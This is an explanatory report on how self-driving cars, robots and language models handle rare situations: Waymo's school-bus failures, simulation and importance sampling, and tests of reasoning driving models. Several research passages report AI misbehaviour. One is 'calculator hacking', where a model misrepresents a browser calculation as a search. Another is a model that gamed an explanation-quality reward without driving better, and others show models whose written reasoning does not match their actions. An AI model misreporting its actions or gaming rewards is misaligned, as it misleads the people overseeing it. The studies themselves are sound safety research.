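Suppose model A fails on 0.1% of ordinary scenes and on every fallen rider, while model B fails on 0.15% of every kind of scene. Model A does better under ordinary training, because riders are so rare that they hardly affect its average. Model B does better under scenario boosting, because its worst scenario has a failure rate of 0.15% rather than 100%. But B fails about 50% more often overall, so scenario boosting could make the roads more dangerous if ordinary failures were as serious as the rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also consider a long average time between failures necessary, and a developer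 would have to balance the two goals.

An AI agent called Meteor searches for the worst scenario using an index of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has described each clip in about 120 words and scored the clip for properties such as rarity and visibility. Given a failure by the current model, Meteor proposes a cause. In one example, it proposed that the model has trouble recognising people unless a head, a torso and legs are all visible.

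Meteor then searches the index with phrases such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood". It runs the driving model on the results and accepts the proposed cause if the loss is significantly worse than average. The matching examples go into training. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a companion tool, Genario, that generates more examples when there are too few real ones.

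This could speed up search and labelling considerably, and testing a proposed cause on fresh examples is better than guessing from one crash. But the maximum covers only scenarios the agent can name. Mobileye says Meteor doesn't target "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they are essentially unrepeatable. If such combinations make up a large part of the remaining danger, the method won't reduce that part. A high loss can also mean that a scene has several acceptable answers. The worst-scoring scenario may then be the most ambiguous one, and more training on it would achieve little.

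Mobileye's evidence consists of examples of proposed causes, search phrases and retrieved images. It doesn't include error rates before and after training, how many of Meteor's proposals survived testing, how often a repair made something else worse, or a comparison with simpler ways of finding hard cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". A falling rate of newly discovered scenarios would support that claim, but they don't report one.

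### The school buses in Austin

A stopped school bus should be an easy case for the repair loop. It is a recognized situation with standard signals and a clear legal rule, and cars encounter it every school day. Texas law requires drivers to stop for the flashing red lights or extended stop arm, and to stay stopped.

Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 buses since 2024. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, illegal passes by all drivers have since fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, partly because fewer drivers reoffend. In the school year that began in August 2025, the cameras also recorded Waymo's cars passing buses illegally. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all.

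Waymo dates the problem to a software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found a cause. NHTSA opened an investigation that month after an incident in Atlanta, and said that earlier incidents were likely, given that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

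On October 30 Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet between November 5 and 17. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo told the district on November 5 that the updates were in place. By November 20 the district had counted five more violations. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, since the rollout had only begun on the day of the letter. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

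In early December the district tried to help by supplying test cases. It provided a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, Waymo brought two cars, and for four hours district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Waymo described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Two or three more violations followed, but Waymo would have needed time to train on the recordings, test the result and release it, so the violations don't prove the recordings were useless.

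On December 10 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded an update that all of them had received by November 17, and it made no further changes to the cars. Violations "after the recall" are therefore further evidence about that update, not about a second repair.

The best-documented later case happened on January 12, 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

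By March, the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers usually don't reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Another Waymo passed a bus on March 25, and Talk 1370 reports that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Those incidents show that the fault, or something with the same result, persisted, but not that the rate went up, because the period after the fix is far longer than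 the period before it. NHTSA has kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If so, the loop may eventually have worked. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues one.

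### Why the violations continued

Waymo's account explains why more pictures of school buses wouldn't have prevented the original fault. Its software includes features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and these had been there for some time without causing this problem. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

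The car had therefore recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly, but a second, sensible rule then overrode the rule to stop. This was a regression, and the loop's tests should have caught it before release. They would have had to simulate the whole encounter, including the wait, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success. Waymo fixed the problem by prioritising staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way.

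That account can't explain everything that happened later. On January 12 the car stopped, requested help and waited, then left because a person gave the wrong answer. The question it sent suggests that the software had not determined whether the bus's signals were active, which is a recognition problem. Waymo's collection of light patterns in December is also consistent with a recognition problem, although the company hasn't said that such a problem caused any particular violation. Engineers used one name, "stopped school bus", for at least two failures that needed different repairs. The missing mass should count kinds of situation by what a single repair can fix, so these failures belong to more than one kind.

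A low failure rate can also go unnoticed in a common situation. The 12 citations in Waymo's filing came over about seven weeks, a little under two a week. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so they received a little under one citation per million miles. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped school buses a week, a number chosen only for illustration, it handled about 999 in 1,000 correctly, not counting unticketed violations. The failures probably depended on details such as the angle of the bus, the traffic behind it and how long it waited.

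Low failure rates also make a repair slow to confirm. If a car makes no mistakes in n independent encounters, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate was under one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation, or 15 weeks of driving at the same assumed 2,000 a week. A four-hour session in a car park can't show that a failure has become that rare, though it can supply useful examples.

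Waymo could have routed around the school bus problem by keeping its cars off the road during the hours the district named, but it relied on the repair instead. In a later recall over closed freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until a fix was ready, according to NHTSA. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so a full independent account of the causes may not arrive until 2027 or early 2028.

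### Robots that learn from corrections

Robot developers can use a tighter version of the loop, in which a person watches the robot work, takes over by teleoperation (direct control of its movements) when something goes wrong, and hands control back once the robot has recovered. These corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such recoveries, because a skilled demonstrator seldom gets a sleeve caught or crushes a box.

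Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used this method for π*0.6, a model presented in November 2025. The training data combined human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections made during those attempts. A separate network learned to estimate how far the robot was from finishing a task, and therefore whether an action had helped more or less than expected. The company labelled actions as good or bad, trained the model on both, and then had it produce good ones.

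The tasks included folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These gains count as coverage in this report because the robot can do more without help.

However, they come from repeated practice at a few chosen jobs, with further training for each one. That is better evidence that corrections make a robot reliable at familiar work than that they prepare it for events it will meet once a year. Physical Intelligence could also let its robots fail repeatedly to collect corrections, because a spoiled coffee costs very little. A company running driverless cars near schools has to get most of its examples of failure some other way.

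## Simulating rare events

Developers can make a simulated car fail near a school as often as they like. They use simulated failures to train systems and to estimate how often those systems will fail. Training examples can include a rare event far more often than it happens on the road, which is useful as long as the right response in the simulator is also the right response outside it. To estimate a failure rate, developers must also know how often each scene occurs in real traffic. For example, a thousand simulated fallen motorcyclists might teach a car to recognise a rider on the ground, but developers can't convert the car's score on them into crashes per million miles without knowing how often riders fall in front of cars.

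### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate

Suppose a car crashes on one in a million simulated trips. After k crashes, the relative standard error of the estimated crash rate is about 1/√k. Reducing this error to 10% therefore requires 100 crashes, or about 100 million trips.

Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer trips. The simulator alters the traffic to make crashes more common, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If the altered traffic causes a crash on one trip in a hundred, the simulator needs only 10,000 trips to produce 100 crashes. Each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 trips, which is again one in a million.

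In general, a crash on a simulated trip x has the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that trip in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of trips gives the right crash rate on average. The figure of 10,000 trips assumes that all crashes have the same weight, and more trips are necessary if the weights vary.

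The method works only if q(x) is above zero, and in practice well above zero, for every trip that could occur in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from cars cutting in and half from pedestrians stepping out from behind vans. If the altered traffic never includes those pedestrians, the estimate will settle at half the true rate. Simulating more trips won't correct the error, but it will make the engineers more confident in the estimate.

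The estimate is hardly better if the altered traffic produces a pedestrian crash once in 10 million trips. In 999 out of 1,000 studies of 10,000 trips, there will be no such crash, and the estimate will again be about half the true rate. In the remaining study, a single crash with a weight of 5 will raise the estimate to about 500 times the true rate. The average over all the studies is correct, but a developer usually runs only one study.

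### Teaching simulated traffic to cause crashes

Claims that simulation can speed up safety testing by a factor of thousands draw heavily on *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). In that paper, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test a self-driving car. Most of the time, the other vehicles behave as they do in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest danger will make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

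The network learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it earns a higher reward when the crash estimate is less noisy. Ordinary reinforcement learning suffers from the curse of rarity because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful. The "dense" version deletes those moments and joins the rest. In a preliminary experiment, where the goal was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned the task, while the ordinary version made no progress.

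In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The trained traffic raised the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test. This reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the true rate to within 30% by a factor of about 2,100, from 190 million to 91,000. The second factor is smaller because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

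Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the crash rates agreed. This is a much stronger check than most simulation studies offer. But at the stated crash rate, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed a 25% difference in the overall crash rate and much larger differences in the rate of any one type of crash.

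The largest speed-ups come from two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles that the researchers fed into its software. The estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic for the same precision. The last two figures must be calculations, since nobody could run that many tests with a real car.

The simulated rare events are mainly vehicles moving in unusual ways on roads of various shapes. The simulation leaves out weather, road debris, temporary roadworks and the worker with the stop sign. The network also controls the hostile manoeuvres of only one vehicle at a time, so the method does less to increase the frequency of crashes that require two drivers to misbehave at once. Feng and colleagues say that extending the method to several vehicles would be straightforward.

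A year later, Liu and Feng, two members of the same team, called the method a significant step but said that the field still lacked a theory of how to use data on rare events. Researchers must also identify the critical moments separately for each task. They have since applied importance sampling to language models, with smaller gains in efficiency.

### Worlds that a model generates

This kind of simulator represents other vehicles as little more than positions and speeds, so it can't test whether driving software would recognise them in camera images. A generative world model can also produce the sensor data. It is a neural network that uses recent observations and a proposed action to predict what will happen next. The driving software can then act on each prediction and receive a new one.

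*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys dozens of world models. Their inputs include camera images, text, vehicle paths and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Some models generate video showing several camera views at once, and others generate lidar data or a three-dimensional forecast of which spaces will be occupied. Developers also train driving policies by letting them practise inside the models' predictions.

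Each prediction builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate, and a long simulation can drift from anything that would really happen. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving. A simulated road might look perfect while the cars on it brake in a way no driver would.

Waymo announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and matching lidar data. Engineers can specify the car's actions, set the layout of the scene, or describe what they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. These suggest that a model trained on a wide range of video can depict things that a fleet has hardly ever recorded. It is much harder to establish whether the simulated lidar data for the elephant are accurate,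 because that would take recordings of real elephants from Waymo's own sensors.

### Rebuilding dashcam videos

Ordinary drivers' dashcams have already recorded many rare scenes. *Dash2Sim* rebuilds 4,244 of them, all in work zones, from 35 hours of video in 17 American cities. In video from a single camera, a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away, so the software works out the scale by matching the video to Google Street View images, whose locations are known. It then adds the cones, barriers and vehicles and places the scene on a public map.

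To find bad reconstructions, the researchers replayed each driver's original path in the simulator. None of the drivers had caused an incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstructed scene or the map. 2,201 scenes passed this check. Three learned planners trained only on ordinary driving scored between 18 and 33 out of 100 on these scenes. A rule-based planner scored 53, and a planner that combined learning with safety rules scored 57.5. The scores barely improved when the researchers removed all moving traffic, so the main difficulty was the layout of the work zones. The planners received the exact position of every object, so the test didn't measure whether they could recognise a cone.

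The scenes are also useful for training. Training on data from one city improved the weakest planner's score across all 17 cities, and training on data from all of them raised it from about 18 to about 24. This is some evidence that a system can learn to cover work zones from simulation, but the planner still did badly, and both scores come from the simulator.

The videos show only daytime driving in good weather and contain no crashes. Near misses are among the scenes the researchers most wanted, but they tend to fail the replay check because the scoring rewards uneventful driving. The simulated drivers can't follow a flagger's directions. It is still unclear whether a planner's score predicts its behaviour on real roads.

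### Letting language models play the road users

Language models can also act out the unusual behaviour. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated person or driver a written role, such as a pedestrian dashing across the road to catch a bus. Every two seconds the model receives a description and a picture of its surroundings and the result of its last action. It then chooses a direction and speed or an action such as picking up an object, and the simulator turns the choice into physically plausible movement.

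The team started with about 80 types of rare situation, which annotators had thought up from their own driving experience, and kept just over 50. They dropped those that depended mainly on appearance, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, which a language model can't simulate the way it can simulate a pedestrian's behavior.

In ten types of scene where software could check the outcome, the simulated road users did what they were supposed to 89% of the time. The simulated pedestrians' speeds were less realistic, averaging 2.04 metres per second compared with 0.97 in the real recordings. Some of the difference may be intended, because people running for a bus move fast.

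The best of eight planners scored 0.77 out of 1 for safety on the scenes most likely to cause collisions. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues recorded the pedestrians' movements beforehand and replayed them for every planner, so those pedestrians couldn't react to the car. In a second set of tests the road users did react, and a full run took 15.1 hours instead of 1.5. The longer running time is a serious drawback for a method meant to cover many rare situations.

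### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models can simulate a release by replaying old conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests with about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast of how often a model would misbehave was off by a factor of 1.5. But the method uses ordinary sampling, which doesn't increase the share of rare events, and OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

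In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 about "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools respond. With a perfect environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For many behaviours, assuming that the old model's rate would continue worked about as well as the simulation, which was most useful when the rate had changed substantially.

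Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast rarer behaviour. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each query in a test set, even if it never did so during the test. The queries with the highest p matter most, and the highest p increases in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

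They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the highest scores, plotting the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ against ψ gives roughly a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extending the line assumes that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. This tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more tenfold increases should shrink it to 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about one in 2,400.

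The main tests used queries that asked Anthropic's models for instructions for making dangerous substances. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but forecasts that close may be accurate enough for a developer to judge whether to expect a behaviour after release.

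Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than counting every harmful answer. A smaller test that looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer also gave accurate forecasts. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, and popular models receive billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers adapt.

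Importance sampling can estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then gave each of those answers less weight to correct for the change. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Testing each query only once can miss most of the risk. One small model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

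To meet the coverage condition, Angell and colleagues can mix some of the original model into the altered one, so that every answer the original could give remains possible. But an answer, like the pedestrians behind the vans, may still be too rare to appear in a few hundred samples. The estimates also depend on how a request is worded. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, so a developer who tested only the original wording would badly underestimate the risk.

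### Checking a simulation where there is little to compare it with

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is enough to check a probability of one in a thousand. They also report a probability of five in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm. Simulated traffic has the same problem, because developers most need a simulator when they have few real examples to test it against.

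*SevDiff* (Laughter, 2026) trained a model to generate near-collisions between two vehicles at a requested severity, measured as the seconds left before a crash if neither vehicle changed speed. The training data came from more than 1,000 vehicles on a Chinese expressway but contained only 468 usable encounters, 19 of them in the group centred on one second. For requests between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the generated encounters were always within half a second of the target. The model can therefore match a requested severity in this range, but 19 examples are far too few to establish that real drivers behave like the simulated ones when they are one second from a crash.

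The probabilities of simulated events are as hard to check as the scenes. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They generate the test prompts from a mathematical distribution, so each prompt has a well-defined probability, but their results change substantially with a different distribution. They therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as forecasts of what users will see.

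For driving, a developer can choose q(x), the probability of a scene in the simulator, but has to estimate P(x), its probability on real roads, from real-world data. Recordings give a good estimate of P(x) for cars cutting in, but almost no basis for estimating it for an elephant on a freeway. A simulator can still show how a car would respond to an elephant if someone thinks to ask for one or a model happens to generate one, but without a good estimate of P(x), it can't show how much elephants add to the car's crash rate.

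## Handling situations the system has never met

A car that could work out what to do about any large animal in the road wouldn't need an elephant in its training data. In Tech Brew, Ed Olson of May Mobility compares collecting edge cases to trying to catch every Pokémon, and says the approach fails because new situations keep turning up. He thinks learning to drive by memorisation takes hundreds of millions of miles, and that a system with some understanding of how people behave would need far fewer. He also thinks general vision software already handles strange objects such as a disco ball fairly well, but that situations that depend on what people are doing need reasoning.

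Most rare situations are unfamiliar arrangements of familiar things, and anyone who knows how those things behave can predict what each possible action would lead to. A new driver who has never seen a mattress fall off a lorry still knows that it will slide and that the car behind may brake. She learned that from sixteen years of watching objects and people, not from driving lessons. A model trained on a large part of the internet's text and images may have picked up much of the same knowledge before it sees any driving data.

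The comparison also shows what could go wrong. New drivers have had sixteen years of training, much of it in moving around the physical world, which is harder to learn from text and images. They also crash more often than experienced drivers. And a model might be able to describe the mattress without that knowledge affecting how it steers.

### From images to a path

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to produce movements as well as words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that Nvidia built for driving. Nvidia started with a model it had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers meant to teach physical common sense. It then trained the model to predict the car's path over the next six seconds, using recorded driving drawn from a collection of 80,000 hours in 25 countries.

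The next step uses 700,000 video clips with short written explanations, which Nvidia calls chains of causation. Each explanation gives a driving decision and its visible causes, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. Another model writes most of the explanations. It uses the six seconds after the decision to determine what the driver did, but picks the causes only from the two seconds before it, so that an explanation doesn't cite something the driver couldn't yet have seen.

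The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for explanations that a stronger model rates as sound, and for paths that match the explanation, are smooth and free of collisions, and stay close to the human driver's. In use, the model first generates its explanation, and a smaller network then turns the images and the explanation into a path. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

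Nvidia compared a version trained with explanations to one trained on the same clips without them, in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. With explanations, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario and well within the margin of error. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but only from 0.86 to 0.87 km when close encounters from behind were excluded. This is modest evidence that explanations help, mostly with staying on the road.

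A smaller experiment in the same work is more worrying, because the model learned to write better explanations without driving better. When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the model's paths moved further from the human driver's, and the agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that score to 0.85.

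### Whether the path follows the reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tests this on a larger scale with its KITScenes LongTail dataset. The thousand scenarios come from two years of driving in south-west Germany and include road closures, accidents and bad weather. A model receives camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and plans the next five seconds. The plan scores up to 10 if it is like the expert driver's path, up to 7 if it has the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, up to 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction, and 0 if it leads to a crash.

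Alpamayo 2, a later model in Nvidia's series, did best, with an average score of 5.06. Three of the four driving models that write out their reasoning scored higher than all three that don't, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52. This is consistent with reasoning helping, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the higher scores. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5, the score for a path that resembles none of the reference paths.

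The researchers then compared each model's written text with the path it planned. They used software to extract four actions from the text, steering and acceleration for the first three seconds and for the last two, and checked each against the path. Across ten models, all four actions matched in only 3% to 50% of scenarios. This test is strict, since one mismatch is enough to fail it. For Alpamayo 2, 56% of the individual actions matched.

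For eight of the ten models, the written actions were better than the planned path. When the researchers converted the text directly into a path, using a simple model of how a car moves, those models' scores went up. In these cases the knowledge was there and didn't reach the steering. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which planned better than they wrote. The researchers also removed the reasoning from the four driving models:

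| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning | Scenarios in which all four actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |

Removing the written reasoning made almost no difference. The Alpamayo models' planned paths got only moderately worse even when the researchers turned up the randomness until the reasoning was nonsense. So the text Alpamayo 2 writes just before it acts doesn't explain why it is the best planner of the group. The model may still reason internally in ways that never appear in the text. The test is also a poor measure of how the models handle situations where drivers have to negotiate, because other road users didn't react to the planned paths.

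### Reasoning as training material

Written reasoning could still be useful as training data. *nuReasoning* tests this on 20,000 difficult clips from the fleet of Motional, a robotaxi company. The clips have three kinds of label: where things are and how they are moving, why the driver acted as they did, and how risky the alternatives would have been. The researchers trained several versions of one model on the same clips, changing only the labels.

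Trained without reasoning labels, the model scored 64.98 out of 100 for planning. Trained with all three kinds, it scored 73.09, and its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. It didn't write out any reasoning during the test. A version that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent version that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At 30 mph, a car covers about 20 metres in the extra second and a half. Nvidia's improvement in simulation may also have come from the training, because its comparison changed both the training and what the model wrote during the test.

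Alpamayo 1.5, which had no training on Motional's data, scored only 50.45. Most of the shortfall came from the half of the basic score that depends on resembling the human driver. It scored 90.3 on avoiding at-fault collisions, about the same as DiffusionDrive (90.2), a planner that the researchers had trained on the dataset. It therefore handled hard cases from an unfamiliar fleet about as safely as a model trained on that fleet's data.

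Neither was safe enough to drive alone. The best version of the researchers' own model scored 96.25 on collisions, so at least one in 27 of its planned paths included a collision. The clips are deliberately difficult, and a real car would revise its plan several times a second, so the figure isn't the rate at which a real car would crash.

Experience of similar situations still mattered a lot. When the researchers limited work zones to a fifth of the training clips, the score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, although some of that drop may be due to having less data overall. A model trained on an older dataset of more ordinary driving scored 52.63. The test clips are also of the same general types as the training clips, so to test Olson's claim properly, researchers would have to remove a whole kind of situation from training, such as every worker with a hand-held sign, and then see how the car handles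 one.

The scores may also be too high. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a planner's path added danger compared with the human driver's in 151 of the rare scenes Waymo had released. They found an added threat in 65% of paths from their reconstruction of Poutine, the planner that had scored close to 8 out of 10 with Waymo's raters, and in 51% of paths from RAP, a planner not built on a language model. Even among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% added a threat. The researchers count poor-quality driving as a threat, so most of these paths weren't about to cause a crash. Threats in their collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's.

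### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robot developers can test how a robot handles novelty more cleanly, because they can take it into a home it has never entered. Physical Intelligence did this with *π0.5* (2025), a vision-language-action model that cleaned kitchens, made beds and hung up towels in homes absent from its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots. The rest came from other robots, including fixed arms in laboratories, and from the web. Performance improved as the company added training homes, and with about 100 it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes.

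The absolute success rate was much less impressive. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) reports a rate of roughly 50% to 80%, depending on the task, and says Physical Intelligence wants 98% to 99% before it sells to consumers. *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain* quotes the company as saying that the model "does not always succeed on the first try".

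Its successor can also do some things that nobody trained it to do. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on both good and bad attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, so that they could later ask for a fast, high-quality attempt with no mistakes. They can also give it a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. This helps when words are too vague. For example, "open the fridge door" doesn't explain how to grip the handle.

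In one test the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though it had practiced folding laundry only on smaller robots. It changed its grip to suit the larger arms and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who were also new to folding shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. This comes about as close as any of these tests to Olson's comparison with a person facing something new.

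Longer unfamiliar tasks were harder. The model couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then used the recorded instructions to train a second model to give the same kind of guidance. The robot could then cover the task without a person guiding it, but someone had to work out the plan first.

The researchers report success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar ones. Variety in the training data seems to make the unfamiliar tasks possible. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data made the model much worse at short new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. The researchers also admit that with so much data, it is hard to be sure a task is new, since related skills may be in it.

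The largest recent test in homes comes from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. In September 2026 it reported sending robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 rented homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An otherwise identical model that started from random weights, without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour, completed 9%. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining helps greatly, but not that this kind is better than others.

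The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it to do all three chores elsewhere. The 56% roughly matches what the company's previous model achieved at a single site where it had been trained. So Figure has removed much of the drop in performance caused by an unfamiliar home, and the remaining failures are largely due to the difficulty of the chores.

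Success rates like these are valuable even though they are far from 98%, because a system that handles most new situations straight away can save its developer a great deal of data collection. But customers who need a robot to do a job every day apparently still have to train it for that job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's latest models for customers to fine-tune on their own data.

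### New theorems

Language models have gone much further with new problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, by Understanding AI (2026), reports that he found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

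It was one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300 problems, only about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

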